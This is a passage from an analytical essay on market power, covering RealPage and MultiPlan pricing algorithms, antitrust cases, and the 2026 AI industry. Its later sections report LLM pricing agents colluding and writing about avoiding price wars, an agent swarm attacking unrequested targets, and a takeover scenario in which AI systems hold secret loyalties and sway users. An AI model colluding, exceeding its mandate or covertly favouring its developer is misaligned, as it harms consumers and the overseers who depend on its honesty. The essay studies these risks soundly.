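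A supplier that can ask hospitals across the country to write to the government has unusual influence, since most members of Congress have a large hospital in their district. But the signatures don't show that Epic pressured anyone. Hospitals had their own worries about privacy, and perhaps about making it easier for patients to go elsewhere.

There is little evidence beyond this. Particle Health's *Complaint* (2024) has a section on Epic's alleged efforts to "stymie" regulation, but Particle is a competitor suing Epic. Nothing publicly known about Epic compares with Archbold's payments to Senator Foraker, and its position has not stopped Texas or the FTC from scrutinizing it. However, outsiders also have fewer ways to learn about Epic's political activity. Much of what is known about UnitedHealth's lobbying comes from a shareholder lawsuit, and Epic has no public shareholders who could bring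 one.

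## Pricing software shared by competing landlords and insurers

Hospitals that share Epic's software still set their own prices, but many American landlords have handed part of that decision to RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents. These landlords are separate companies that are supposed to compete for tenants. RealPage estimates that it has at least 80% of the market for commercial rent-setting software, according to the Justice Department's amended antitrust complaint, *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025).

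The software covers far fewer apartments than that figure suggests, because many landlords buy no such software. Landlords used RealPage's two main products for about 3 million apartments. But the software's share can be much higher locally. According to WSOC-TV, North Carolina's attorney general alleges that landlords used it to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas. If those apartments are counted as having a single decision-maker, that third alone would add about 1,100 points to the concentration index.

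### How RealPage produced a recommended rent

Until a recent settlement changed it, RealPage's pricing software collected the details of every lease in a landlord's building each night, including the rent after discounts and the lease's end date. It collected the same details from competing buildings whose owners used RealPage's products. Landlords who bought only RealPage's accounting or data products also shared their records, which gave the company confidential information on more than 16 million apartments. RealPage's staff also made over 50,000 phone calls a month to landlords to gather more information.

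The software then forecast how many of the 60 apartments would be empty in the coming weeks and how many people would apply for them. It also selected similar buildings nearby and found their lowest and highest rents. If applications exceeded the forecast, or rents at those buildings had risen, it recommended an increase. It used leases from those buildings to estimate how many tenants the landlord would lose at each possible rent. It could recommend a rent above the highest at those buildings but never one below the lowest.

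The software also adjusted rents to stagger the dates on which leases ended. If many apartments in the area were due to become empty in the same month next year, it raised the price of a 12-month lease compared with an 11- or 13-month one, so that fewer landlords would be looking for tenants at once. This adjustment applied even when the landlord had rejected the recommended rent.

### How RealPage encouraged landlords to accept

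Each morning the property manager could accept all the recommendations together, but had to reject them one at a time and give a business reason for each. A RealPage adviser read the reasons and could take a disagreement to the manager's boss. The software could also accept recommendations automatically, by default if they changed the rent by no more than 3% a day and 8% a week. RealPage told its advisers to get reluctant landlords to switch this feature on with a limit of 0%, so that the advisers would later only have to argue for a higher limit.

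RealPage counts a recommendation as accepted if the landlord sets a rent within 1% of it. If the software recommends $2,000 and the manager chooses $1,920, that counts as a rejection. By this definition, landlords accepted 40–50% of recommendations between 2017 and mid-2023, but more than 85% of rents were within 5% of the recommendation. The 5% measure can overstate the software's influence, because managers would often have chosen a rent in that range without seeing the recommendation.

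### Two landlords and one recommendation

A small example shows how a common recommendation can raise two companies' profits although they never communicate. Two landlords own similar buildings, and an occupied apartment costs either of them $400 a month to run. If a landlord charges *p* and the other charges *r*, the number of apartments the first one fills is

*q* = 140 − 0.1*p* + 0.05*r*

| First landlord's rent | Second landlord's rent | First landlord's monthly profit | Second landlord's monthly profit |
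|---|---|---|---|
| $1,200 | $1,200 | $64,000 | $64,000 |
| $1,400 | $1,400 | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| $1,600 | $1,600 | $72,000 | $72,000 |
| $1,300 | $1,600 | $81,000 | $54,000 |

If each landlord chooses the most profitable rent given what the other charges, both end up at $1,200 and fill 80 apartments each. If both license the same software and charge the $1,600 it recommends, each fills only 60 apartments but makes $8,000 more profit a month. If they distrust the software and raise rents only halfway, to $1,400, each still gains $6,000 a month, so a low acceptance rate doesn't prove that a recommendation is harmless.

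The software could arrive at $1,600 by mistake. If only one landlord raises the rent by $100, that landlord loses ten tenants, some of them to the other building. If both raise it by $100, each loses only five. If the software's data come mostly from times when the two rents rose together, it will estimate that a landlord loses five tenants for each $100 increase. If that estimate were right, $1,600 would be the most profitable rent.

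Either landlord could earn an extra $9,000 a month for a while by dropping to $1,300. But if the other responded by returning to $1,200, both would be back at $64,000 a month, and the one who cut first would have given up $8,000 a month from then on. Two landlords would probably both stay at $1,600. If there were fifty, each would be more tempted to undercut the rest, and anything that discouraged managers from rejecting recommendations would matter more.

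### Estimates of the effect on rents

The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim worked out which American apartment buildings used pricing software between 2005 and 2019. Buildings with the software raised rents faster than others when the economy was strong and cut them faster when it was weak, as a landlord with better information would. Calder-Wang and Kim then estimated how renters choose between buildings, and found that rents looked more like those of software users maximising their joint profit than those of landlords each maximising their own. They estimated the resulting rent increase at about $25 a month per apartment.

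In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers used a similar model and estimated the cost to renters at $70 a month, or $3.8 billion in 2023. The two estimates differ almost threefold. Both depend on a model of what rents would have been if the landlords had competed, because those rents can't be observed directly. If the model understates how attached renters are to a particular building, for example, ordinary market power will look like coordination.

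RealPage blames high rents on a shortage of housing, and this must be most of the explanation. Bloomberg Government's *Thoma Bravo’s RealPage Sued by US in Rental Collusion Case* reports that average rents had risen 33% since the start of the pandemic, according to an index by the property website Zillow. For an apartment that used to cost $1,500 a month, that is an increase of $495, and even the higher estimate would account for only about a seventh of it.

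### Why shared software may not be an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, but companies may lawfully charge the same price if they haven't agreed to do so. For example, two petrol stations on the same corner can watch each other's signs and match every change. In the example of the landlords, each has signed a contract with the software company, but they have made no agreement with each other.

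Courts sometimes infer the missing agreement. In *Interstate Circuit*, a 1939 case, a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter asking them to impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. The letter named all eight as recipients, so each distributor knew what the others had been asked to do. They complied, and the Supreme Court found that this was enough to establish a conspiracy. Lawyers call this arrangement hub and spoke. The hard part is usually proving the rim, meaning that the competitors were relying on one another as well as dealing with the same supplier.

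The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six landlords as defendants in January 2025. It alleged that the landlords had agreed to share confidential data and to use the software as RealPage designed it, which aligned their rents. It also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for rent-setting software, arguing that an honest competitor could not match its data. RealPage replied that its software was "purposely built to be legally compliant".

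The government had unusually good evidence. A RealPage vice president had said that landlords who used the software would "likely move in unison versus against each other". One landlord said of another RealPage product that using subscribers' confidential data to suggest rents was "classic price fixing". Landlords had also swapped information directly. In 2018, for instance, a director at Greystar, a very large landlord, gave a competitor her company's settings for accepting recommendations automatically. The next supplier's customers may be more careful, so the case is a poor guide to companies that share only an algorithm.

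In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, rejected a claim by Las Vegas hotel guests against several hotels that used the same pricing software. The hotels had not pooled confidential information through the software or promised to follow its recommendations. A shared AI system that set health premiums from public data might be lawful for the same reason.

### The RealPage settlements

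RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025. It paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, as Fortune (2025) reported. A judge approved the deal in May 2026, according to Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. The order lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains its main terms:

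- When the software recommends a rent, it may generally use only the landlord's own data and public information.
- RealPage may train its models on other landlords' confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. It can't use confidential rents for this, except in one model that predicts whether tenants will renew.
- The software must be as free to go below the market range as above it, and each landlord must choose its own limits for automatic acceptance.
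- RealPage may not pay or pressure landlords to accept recommendations.
- A monitor checks compliance for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months, and the government can inspect the code.

Access to the code is a real advantage, which the families suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict don't have.

In *Closing Costs*, a commentary for the American Antitrust Institute, Fisher (2026) accepts the settlement's goals but questions whether its terms will achieve them. In *AAI Files Comments with DOJ on Proposed RealPage Settlement*, the institute worries that RealPage could remain an "algorithmic cartel manager". The two-landlord example supports this worry. Landlords advertise their rents, so software restricted to public data could still detect that the two rents rise together and misestimate how many tenants a landlord would lose by raising the rent. But it would no longer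 have data on discounts, renewals or the dates when a competitor's apartments will become vacant, which should make its recommendations less coordinated.

In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved class-action settlements worth nearly $360 million in renters' lawsuit against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The total is less than a tenth of what the Council of Economic Advisers estimated renters had overpaid in 2023 alone.

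Several states are still suing RealPage, and a judge has refused to dismiss their case, as Nguyen (2026) announced for Oregon on 2 October in *Court Sides with Attorney General Rayfield*. The landlord LivCor has agreed to pay a group of states $7 million and stop using other landlords' confidential data, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026). Greystar made a separate $7 million deal with nine states. A judge has cancelled the March 2027 date for the District of Columbia's jury trial, Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports.

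RealPage's influence over rents was fairly easy to reduce, despite the litigation. Nobody had to split or sell a company, and landlords kept renting apartments while engineers rewrote the software. A landlord who stops using it can set rents with a spreadsheet the next day, because property managers still know how. An insurer that had dismissed its underwriters could not go back to pricing policies by hand that quickly.

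### MultiPlan and what insurers pay doctors

MultiPlan, which renamed itself Claritev in 2025, does something similar for health insurers. Insurers negotiate prices in advance only with the doctors in their networks. Suppose a surgeon outside the network bills $10,000 for an operation. The insurer sends the bill to MultiPlan, whose software compares it with other data and recommends paying $2,500. If the insurer agrees, MultiPlan typically earns a percentage of the $7,500 difference, so it earns more when the surgeon is paid less. When an employer pays for the care and the insurer only runs the plan, the insurer may charge the employer a percentage of the difference too.

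*The New York Times* found an extreme example in 2024. The insurer Cigna collected nearly $4.5 million from employers for handling claims from eight addiction treatment centres in California. The centres received $2.6 million, and MultiPlan got $1.2 million.

MultiPlan says it serves more than 700 insurers and other payers. According to the doctors and hospitals suing it, these include all of the 15 largest insurers. The plaintiffs allege a cartel of buyers, which American law treats much like a cartel of sellers. If only one insurer paid out-of-network surgeons poorly, it might lose customers who want to choose their surgeon, but those customers have no better insurer to switch to when its competitors all pay the same low amount.

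Federal judges have gathered the lawsuits in Chicago, before Judge Matthew Kennelly. The Justice Department supported the doctors on the main legal question in March 2025, arguing that competitors can break the law by jointly relying on an algorithm even if each remains free to depart from it. Kennelly let the antitrust claims proceed that June, though the plaintiffs still have to prove them. Plaintiffs filed another complaint in July 2026 against MultiPlan and about two dozen insurers and plan administrators. Romero (2026), in *New lawsuit accuses MultiPlan, insurers of out-of-network pricing "cartel"*, reports their claim that the effects reached even insurers that never used MultiPlan.

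MultiPlan argues that each insurer signs its own contract, chooses its own settings and can ignore the recommendation. It also says that it protects employers and patients from inflated bills. The second argument has some merit, since out-of-network doctors can charge whatever they like and lower payments may reduce premiums. But the savings don't all reach patients. The surgeon can often bill the patient for the remaining $7,500, except in emergencies and some other situations that a federal law has covered since 2022.

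### Can pricing algorithms keep prices high by themselves?

RealPage and MultiPlan are each a single supplier that connects competitors. Economists have also tested whether separate algorithms can learn to avoid competing without a shared supplier.

In a 2020 simulation, Emilio Calvano and three co-authors had two simple learning programs sell competing products. Each began by trying prices at random and gradually repeated those that earned the most. The programs could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate, but they ended up with about 85% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would make. For the two landlords, that would mean about $70,800 a month each instead of $64,000. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, much as human cartels punish cheats, and both then returned to high prices over several rounds. With four programs instead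 of two, the share of the extra profit fell to 56%.

The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. If they set one price a day, even 400,000 rounds would take more than a thousand years. Other economists suspect that some of these high prices were accidental, because the programs stopped experimenting before they had learned that undercutting was profitable.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that language models don't need that training. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer asked copies of GPT-4 to set prices for two competing companies over 300 rounds. The copies set prices above the competitive level. The wording of the instructions made a large difference. Prices were lower, though still above that level, when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor wins sales. Without that statement, the models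 wrote more often in their notes about avoiding a price war.

Later experiments tested how far this depends on the set-up. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) examines whether extra training changes how GPT-4o sets prices, but its baseline is only three runs of 300 rounds for each set of instructions. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) compared identical agents with agents that differed from one another, using the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. Identical agents charged about 22% more than the competitive price. This gap fell to 10% when some agents gave less weight to future profits than others, and to 7% when some had less data. Using models of different sizes did not reduce the gap, because the smaller model tended to follow the larger one.

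That result is reassuring about markets in which every company builds its own system, but much less so about markets with a single supplier. Four insurers that rent the same AI system would share a model and possibly data, which is close to the condition in which prices stayed highest. A rule that kept each insurer's data separate might therefore lower prices even if all four kept the same supplier.

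*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) comes closer to a real market in one respect, because each of its four companies uses a language model from a different developer. Each model made 44,000 pricing decisions. But every agent sees the exact prices its competitors charged in the last 20 rounds, and all four companies have the same costs. Real landlords can see advertised rents but usually not the discounts behind them, unless a company like RealPage shows them. Real companies also have managers who want more customers this quarter, and new competitors who might enter if prices stay high.

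The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing software around 2017. Stephanie Assad and three co-authors found that where two or three stations competed, profit margins rose only if all of them had adopted it. A station with no nearby competitor gained nothing, which suggests that the software weakened competition rather than just setting better prices. However, they had to infer when each station adopted the software from changes in how it set prices, and nobody has done a similar study of language models. One may soon be possible, since Anthropic already offers a blueprint for building AI agents that sell goods, cited in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026). In some tests where AI agents ran whole simulated businesses, they fixed prices with one another.

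### State laws on shared pricing algorithms

Some states have passed laws without waiting for the courts to decide what counts as an agreement. New York's law, in force since December 2025, goes further than the federal settlement by barring landlords from setting rents with software that collects and analyses several landlords' data, even if the data are public. RealPage sued to block the law, arguing that advice based on public information is protected speech. Connecticut's narrower law on rents, aimed at the use of competitors' confidential data, took effect in January 2026. Colorado's legislature also passed a ban in 2025, but Governor Jared Polis vetoed it.

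California's law, also in force since January 2026, matters more for insurers because it applies to every industry. It covers any pricing method that two or more companies use and that relies on competitors' data. A company breaks the law if it uses such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coerces another company into adopting the recommended price. Plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement or coercion, but they no longer have to begin by alleging facts that rule out independent decisions. This makes it easier to get past the first stage of a lawsuit and gives them a better chance of obtaining internal messages like those that were so important to the case against RealPage. The law would probably not reach two insurers whose separate AI systems had each learned that price cuts are unprofitable, because the insurers would have neither a common algorithm nor an agreement.

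## The political and market power of AI developers in 2026

A company that develops a leading AI model can sell it to insurers, hospitals and landlords at the same time, so it could gain influence over many more industries than RealPage has. Two of the largest developers are Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both have grown extremely fast, but neither is close to running insurance or hospital care.

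### Revenue and shares of use

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's report on a securities filing. It had an operating loss of $567 million and disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That sum equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and the Associated Press put the company's value after the first day at roughly $1.75 trillion.

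The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. The revenue gap between OpenAI and Anthropic may be smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts sales through its partners in full. UnitedHealth's yearly revenue is still more than six times what Anthropic would take in over a year at its third-quarter rate.

Investors are betting on much more. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic advertised a total addressable market of $30 trillion before it sold shares. That is what it would earn if every possible customer bought from it, about a quarter of the world's yearly output. The figure is a sales pitch, but it indicates that Anthropic expects to sell to nearly every industry.

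Estimates of market share depend heavily on what they count. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic had 40% of companies' spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Those three shares alone add about 2,770 points to the concentration index, well over the 1,800-point threshold for a highly concentrated market. Akimitsu's score, based on usage instead of spending, is about 1,150, well under the threshold. Among consumers, ChatGPT was far ahead, with about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, but many of them also use other assistants. None of these figures measures how many insurers' claims decisions depend on one model, which would be much better evidence of control of an industry.

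### Selling a model and running an industry

An insurer that rents a model still writes its own coverage rules, holds the contracts with hospitals and pays the claims. It can usually change models too, as Epic has probably done. But the developer still has some influence. If an insurer lets a model decide 10 million claims a year and an update lowers the approval rate from 90% to 88%, patients face 200,000 more refusals a year, even though nobody at the developer or the insurer intended it.

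Both developers have moved further into health care. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which people can connect to their medical records, and a version of ChatGPT for hospitals. Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare, which can look up Medicare's coverage rules and help an insurer review requests for prior authorisation. This is close to the work naviHealth does for UnitedHealth and Humana. But the hospitals and insurers that buy these tools decide how much to delegate to them.

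The developers also compete with some of their customers. A start-up that builds claims software on Claude might find Anthropic selling a similar product. MCI had the same problem when it relied on AT&T's local wires. In *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) argue that whoever controls the underlying models and computing may determine who builds applications for medicine and other fields. Investors take the threat seriously. According to Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, software companies lost about a trillion dollars in market value when Anthropic released Claude Cowork in February 2026 with add-ons for work such as sales and finance.

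In the interview that Angelo reports, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power was concentrating in his industry. He and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei responded with a long defence of the company's approach. Baker's account is second-hand, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic intends.

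### Lobbying, elections and a draft law

OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025. For OpenAI that was about 0.02% of revenue, the same share that Google spent in 2014. Zingales took Google's low spending as a sign of strength, but OpenAI and Anthropic failed to get what they wanted on several important questions in 2026.

Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state laws on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Spending by the two sides partly cancels out, which would not happen with only one developer.

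Anthropic has also tried to shape federal law. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the provision on state laws because the wording was not precise enough.

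In June, Amodei had publicly asked for stronger rules. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The two positions are compatible, since a law can require tests and still make it hard to act on the results. The court requirement would protect Anthropic from hasty government action, but it would also slow the removal of a dangerous model.

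### The request to slow down together

On 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Amodei gave two reasons. First, AI had begun to speed up AI research, which could make systems improve faster than people learn to control them. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

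His plan has three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances.
- The United States and other democracies seek similar limits with authoritarian governments.

Companies could not easily take the second step alone, because one that slows down may lose customers to the others. Employees of several leading developers had made this point in a joint statement in July. But an agreement between competitors to improve their products more slowly closely resembles what section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids. Felstead had warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause (*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026). Amodei therefore asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain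 conversations about safety.

The Supreme Court rejected a similar safety argument in 1978. An association of engineers had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that competitors cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies might answer that they would be agreeing on a safety standard, as many industries lawfully do. That answer is plausible for an agreement to run the same tests before each release, but much less so for an agreement to release fewer models.

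The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether courts could already tell genuine safety cooperation from a cartel, or whether companies needed special protection. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed common federal rules but said the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, agrees that companies have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. For example, the Justice Department can tell companies by letter, in advance, whether it intends to challenge a plan. But the letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs, some of whom had already sued.

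Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action on 18 September. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they claim the companies' leaders agreed to a slowdown when they publicly endorsed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. They say the slowdown will give subscribers less for their money. Public statements of support are weak evidence of an agreement, especially if no company has slowed down. The plaintiffs accept that each company is free to slow down on its own, and that all of them are free to ask the government for rules or an exemption.

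President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would support an antitrust exemption for such powerful companies. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports the personal view of the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, that a company asking for both new regulations and an exemption wants "barriers to entry". Law360 summed up the administration's view in the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. It describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption, whereas Amodei had called his proposal narrow. The difference matters because permission to compare test results would carry far less risk of collusion than permission to agree on release dates.

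Some critics of the administration were suspicious too. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Karpf accepts that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He also points out that the company proposing the slowdown was ahead of its competitors.

### Would safety rules protect the leading companies?

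Rules can protect large companies because much of the cost of complying is fixed. Suppose evaluations and paperwork cost $20 million a year. A developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 4% of its revenue on them, while Anthropic would spend about 0.03%. Investors might then hesitate to fund a new competitor.

Amodei's main answer to this objection is that lawmakers can exempt small companies. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety protocols but exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. Amodei said in an earlier statement that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. The exemption answers the objection for start-ups, but it doesn't help companies just above the threshold, which may be the most likely to challenge the leading developers.

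The effect of a slowdown on competition depends on how the limit works. Suppose the leading model scores 100 on some measure of ability and a competitor's scores 80. If nobody may go above 100 until evaluators are satisfied, the competitor can catch up, and the market becomes more competitive. If every company may improve by at most 10% a year, the scores after a year are 110 and 88, and the leader stays ahead for as long as the rule lasts. Only the second kind of limit could easily be described as a way to protect the leader from competition.

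In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own development, and a broader limit on the pace of progress. He also wrote that Anthropic can improve the industry's safety practices more easily when it is the leading company, though he admitted that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He may sincerely believe that leading helps safety, but this view would justify staying ahead whether or not it was right.

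Europe's top competition official says that competition in AI reduces risk (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). Competition helps with some risks, since an insurer can leave a supplier whose model makes bad decisions. It helps much less when the person harmed is not the customer. An insurer might even prefer a model that wrongly refuses claims, because the harm falls only on patients.

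### How the government made Anthropic withdraw two models

The US government showed its power over AI developers in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An analysis in Lawfare that October described the result as a licensing system in practice.

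Officially, the United States has no such system. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and it stated that it did not require licensing. But a developer that has just seen the government take a competitor's models off the market may not feel free to refuse. Axios' *AI+ Government* noted at the time that the controls had effectively created a licensing regime that could eventually extend to other developers.

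The withdrawal lasted 19 days, while the antitrust cases against Standard Oil and Google took years. Export controls work faster because the Commerce Department can impose them without first proving a violation in court. The episode suggests that an AI developer today, even one with a trillion-dollar valuation, probably could not simply defy the American government.

Anthropic's withdrawal of two of its models is much weaker evidence of what would happen in an industry that depends on a model, because customers could still use Anthropic's older models or buy from a competitor. A much harder test would be to withdraw every model from a company whose models decided most of a country's medical claims. Hospitals would go unpaid, as many did when Change Healthcare went down, and they would press the government to reverse the withdrawal, so the models' owner would hardly need to lobby.

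The government's power can also be misused. *Trump's shadow AI policy* (Axios, 2026) describes a series of interventions in particular companies, with few published standards. A president could use the same methods to reward a developer that helped the government politically or punish one that didn't. Zingales's critics at the American Institute for Economic Research had this danger in mind.

### Personal agents as gatekeepers

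A developer could also gain power over an industry through its customers. Since mid-2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have released personal agents, AI systems that can shop, book appointments and fill in forms for someone. Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (2026) warns that these agents could concentrate market and political power in a few companies.

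Colville (2026) sets out the institute's argument in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*. If most people do their shopping, banking and reading through one agent, its owner decides which sellers and which news they see. The owner could charge sellers high commissions, favour those that pay, and use what it knows about each person to charge them the most they will accept. It could also threaten to cut people off from services they need, which would give it political power beyond its control of information.

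People already use agents to compare health insurance plans. Suppose a family could save $2,000 a year by moving to the best plan, but its agent recommends one that saves $1,700 because that plan's insurer pays the agent's owner a $200 commission. The family has no reason to suspect that a better plan exists. If the same agent advised half the country's households, an insurer that refused to pay commissions would lose a large share of its new customers, even if its plan was the best.

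AI agents could also make insurance markets more competitive. An agent that does all the paperwork removes much of the inertia that keeps people with an expensive insurer. The outcome depends on whether the agent works for the customer or for whoever pays its owner. Medicare already limits human brokers' commissions for selling its private plans, and regulators could apply a similar rule to AI agents.

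Colville expects today's technology giants to win because they can connect an agent to products people already use. Google's assistant can draw on 29 of the company's own products, including Gmail and Maps, and Microsoft's can draw on 18. An independent developer needs permission to connect to many of these, much as a company with a sepsis model needs Epic's permission. Still, six large companies entered the market within months of each other, so the monopoly is only a forecast. Colville agrees that the danger is much smaller if people can change agents easily. That would probably require a way to move an agent's memory and connections to a competitor, just as people can keep their telephone number when they change networks.

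### Present rivalry and the risk of a bust

Ryan Baasch, a senior White House economic official, said in March 2026 that concentration in AI did "not seem to be a problem here right now", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). He pointed to at least five leading developers, which overtake one another on some test every week. A market split equally among five companies would still be highly concentrated under the government's merger guidelines. But the frequent changes in the lead support his view, since a company that may lose its lead next month cannot safely raise its prices.

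The markets that supply AI developers are more concentrated. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, has warned that three companies control two-thirds of the computing power used for AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025). Several inquiries concern this part of the industry. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) describes one, a reported FTC investigation of Arm, which designs processors that other companies build on and has begun to compete with some of those companies in data centre chips.

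The Justice Department is also looking into the chip company Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open to competitors' chips. If it broke that promise gradually, for example by making models run a little better on its own hardware, companies that chose open-weight models to avoid depending on OpenAI or Anthropic could end up depending on Nvidia. Such a change would be hard for outsiders to check, as UnitedHealth's promised firewalls were.

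European officials are examining Nvidia's promise too, but they may lack the power to review the purchase. The EU's rules normally apply only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million in sales within the EU, and Hugging Face has only about $150 million worldwide. An AI company can be important long before it has much revenue, so a test based on sales will miss some of the most important purchases. The European Court of Justice is due to rule in December on whether the EU could review an earlier Nvidia purchase that also fell below the threshold.

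The current competition among AI developers may also depend on easy access to funding. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) argues that if the investment boom collapses, the dominant companies could absorb their weaker rivals, as happened with the railroads. Railroad building went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, and at its peak took nearly 5% of national output (Fortune, 2026). A railroad that had borrowed to lay track still owed the money when traffic fell short. AI developers have made similar commitments to pay for computing. If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing, its $895 billion in commitments could force it to sell itself to one of the companies it owes, while Google could keep funding AI from its advertising profits.

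Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* suggests that open-weight models could soften the effect, because anyone could keep using them after their developer failed. An insurer using one would still have a working model, but it would have to rent or buy the computers to run it.

Authorities would also find it harder to stop mergers in a bust. American law lets a company buy a direct competitor that is about to fail if the competitor cannot reorganise and has no other reasonable buyer. Blocking the sale might only close the failing company and end the service its customers relied on. Hospitals that used its software would probably ask the court to approve the merger.

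## Scenarios in which an AI-run industry cannot be taken back

The British state took India from the East India Company, and American authorities split up Standard Oil and the Bell System, but each case took decades. Three published thought experiments describe how AI could make this kind of intervention impossible. All three scenarios eventually rely on AI that can do nearly all human work.

The scenarios differ in who holds power at the end. If a company's leaders still control their AI, an authority can at least give them orders, and the difficulty is making them obey. If nobody controls the AI, an order to its owner may achieve nothing.

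### An AI company whose leaders keep control

*Extreme power concentration*, an article by Rose Hadshar of the nonprofit Forethought for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes a hypothetical company that keeps control of its AI. In 2029 an American company called Apex AI builds a system that can do AI research as well as human scientists can. Its competitors follow within months. The US government fears that China will overtake it, so it puts all American AI development under a secret council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers.

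By 2032 AI companies generate most of the federal government's tax revenue, and unemployment is rising. The president wants to stop Apex from merging with another developer, Paradox AI, because the new company would control 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's models predict an economic collapse if the merger is blocked, and the president's proposal fails. When citizens ask their AI assistants, most of which are made by Apex or Paradox, they are told that the merger serves the national interest. By 2035 the two companies' executives could openly seize control of the council but don't need to.

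Some of the early steps have begun. AI is speeding up AI research, as Amodei wrote in September, and developers keep some models to themselves. But no developer has a lasting lead, since even open-weight models catch up within months. The step about taxes is much further off. Taking a year of Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter rate, would give the US government a little over 1% of what it collects annually.

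The story depends most on the assumption that Apex's systems could favour Apex undetected. Hadshar calls this a secret loyalty and says only that it may become possible. But officials can repeat a company's arguments without any AI, as the secretary of defense did for AT&T in the 1950s.

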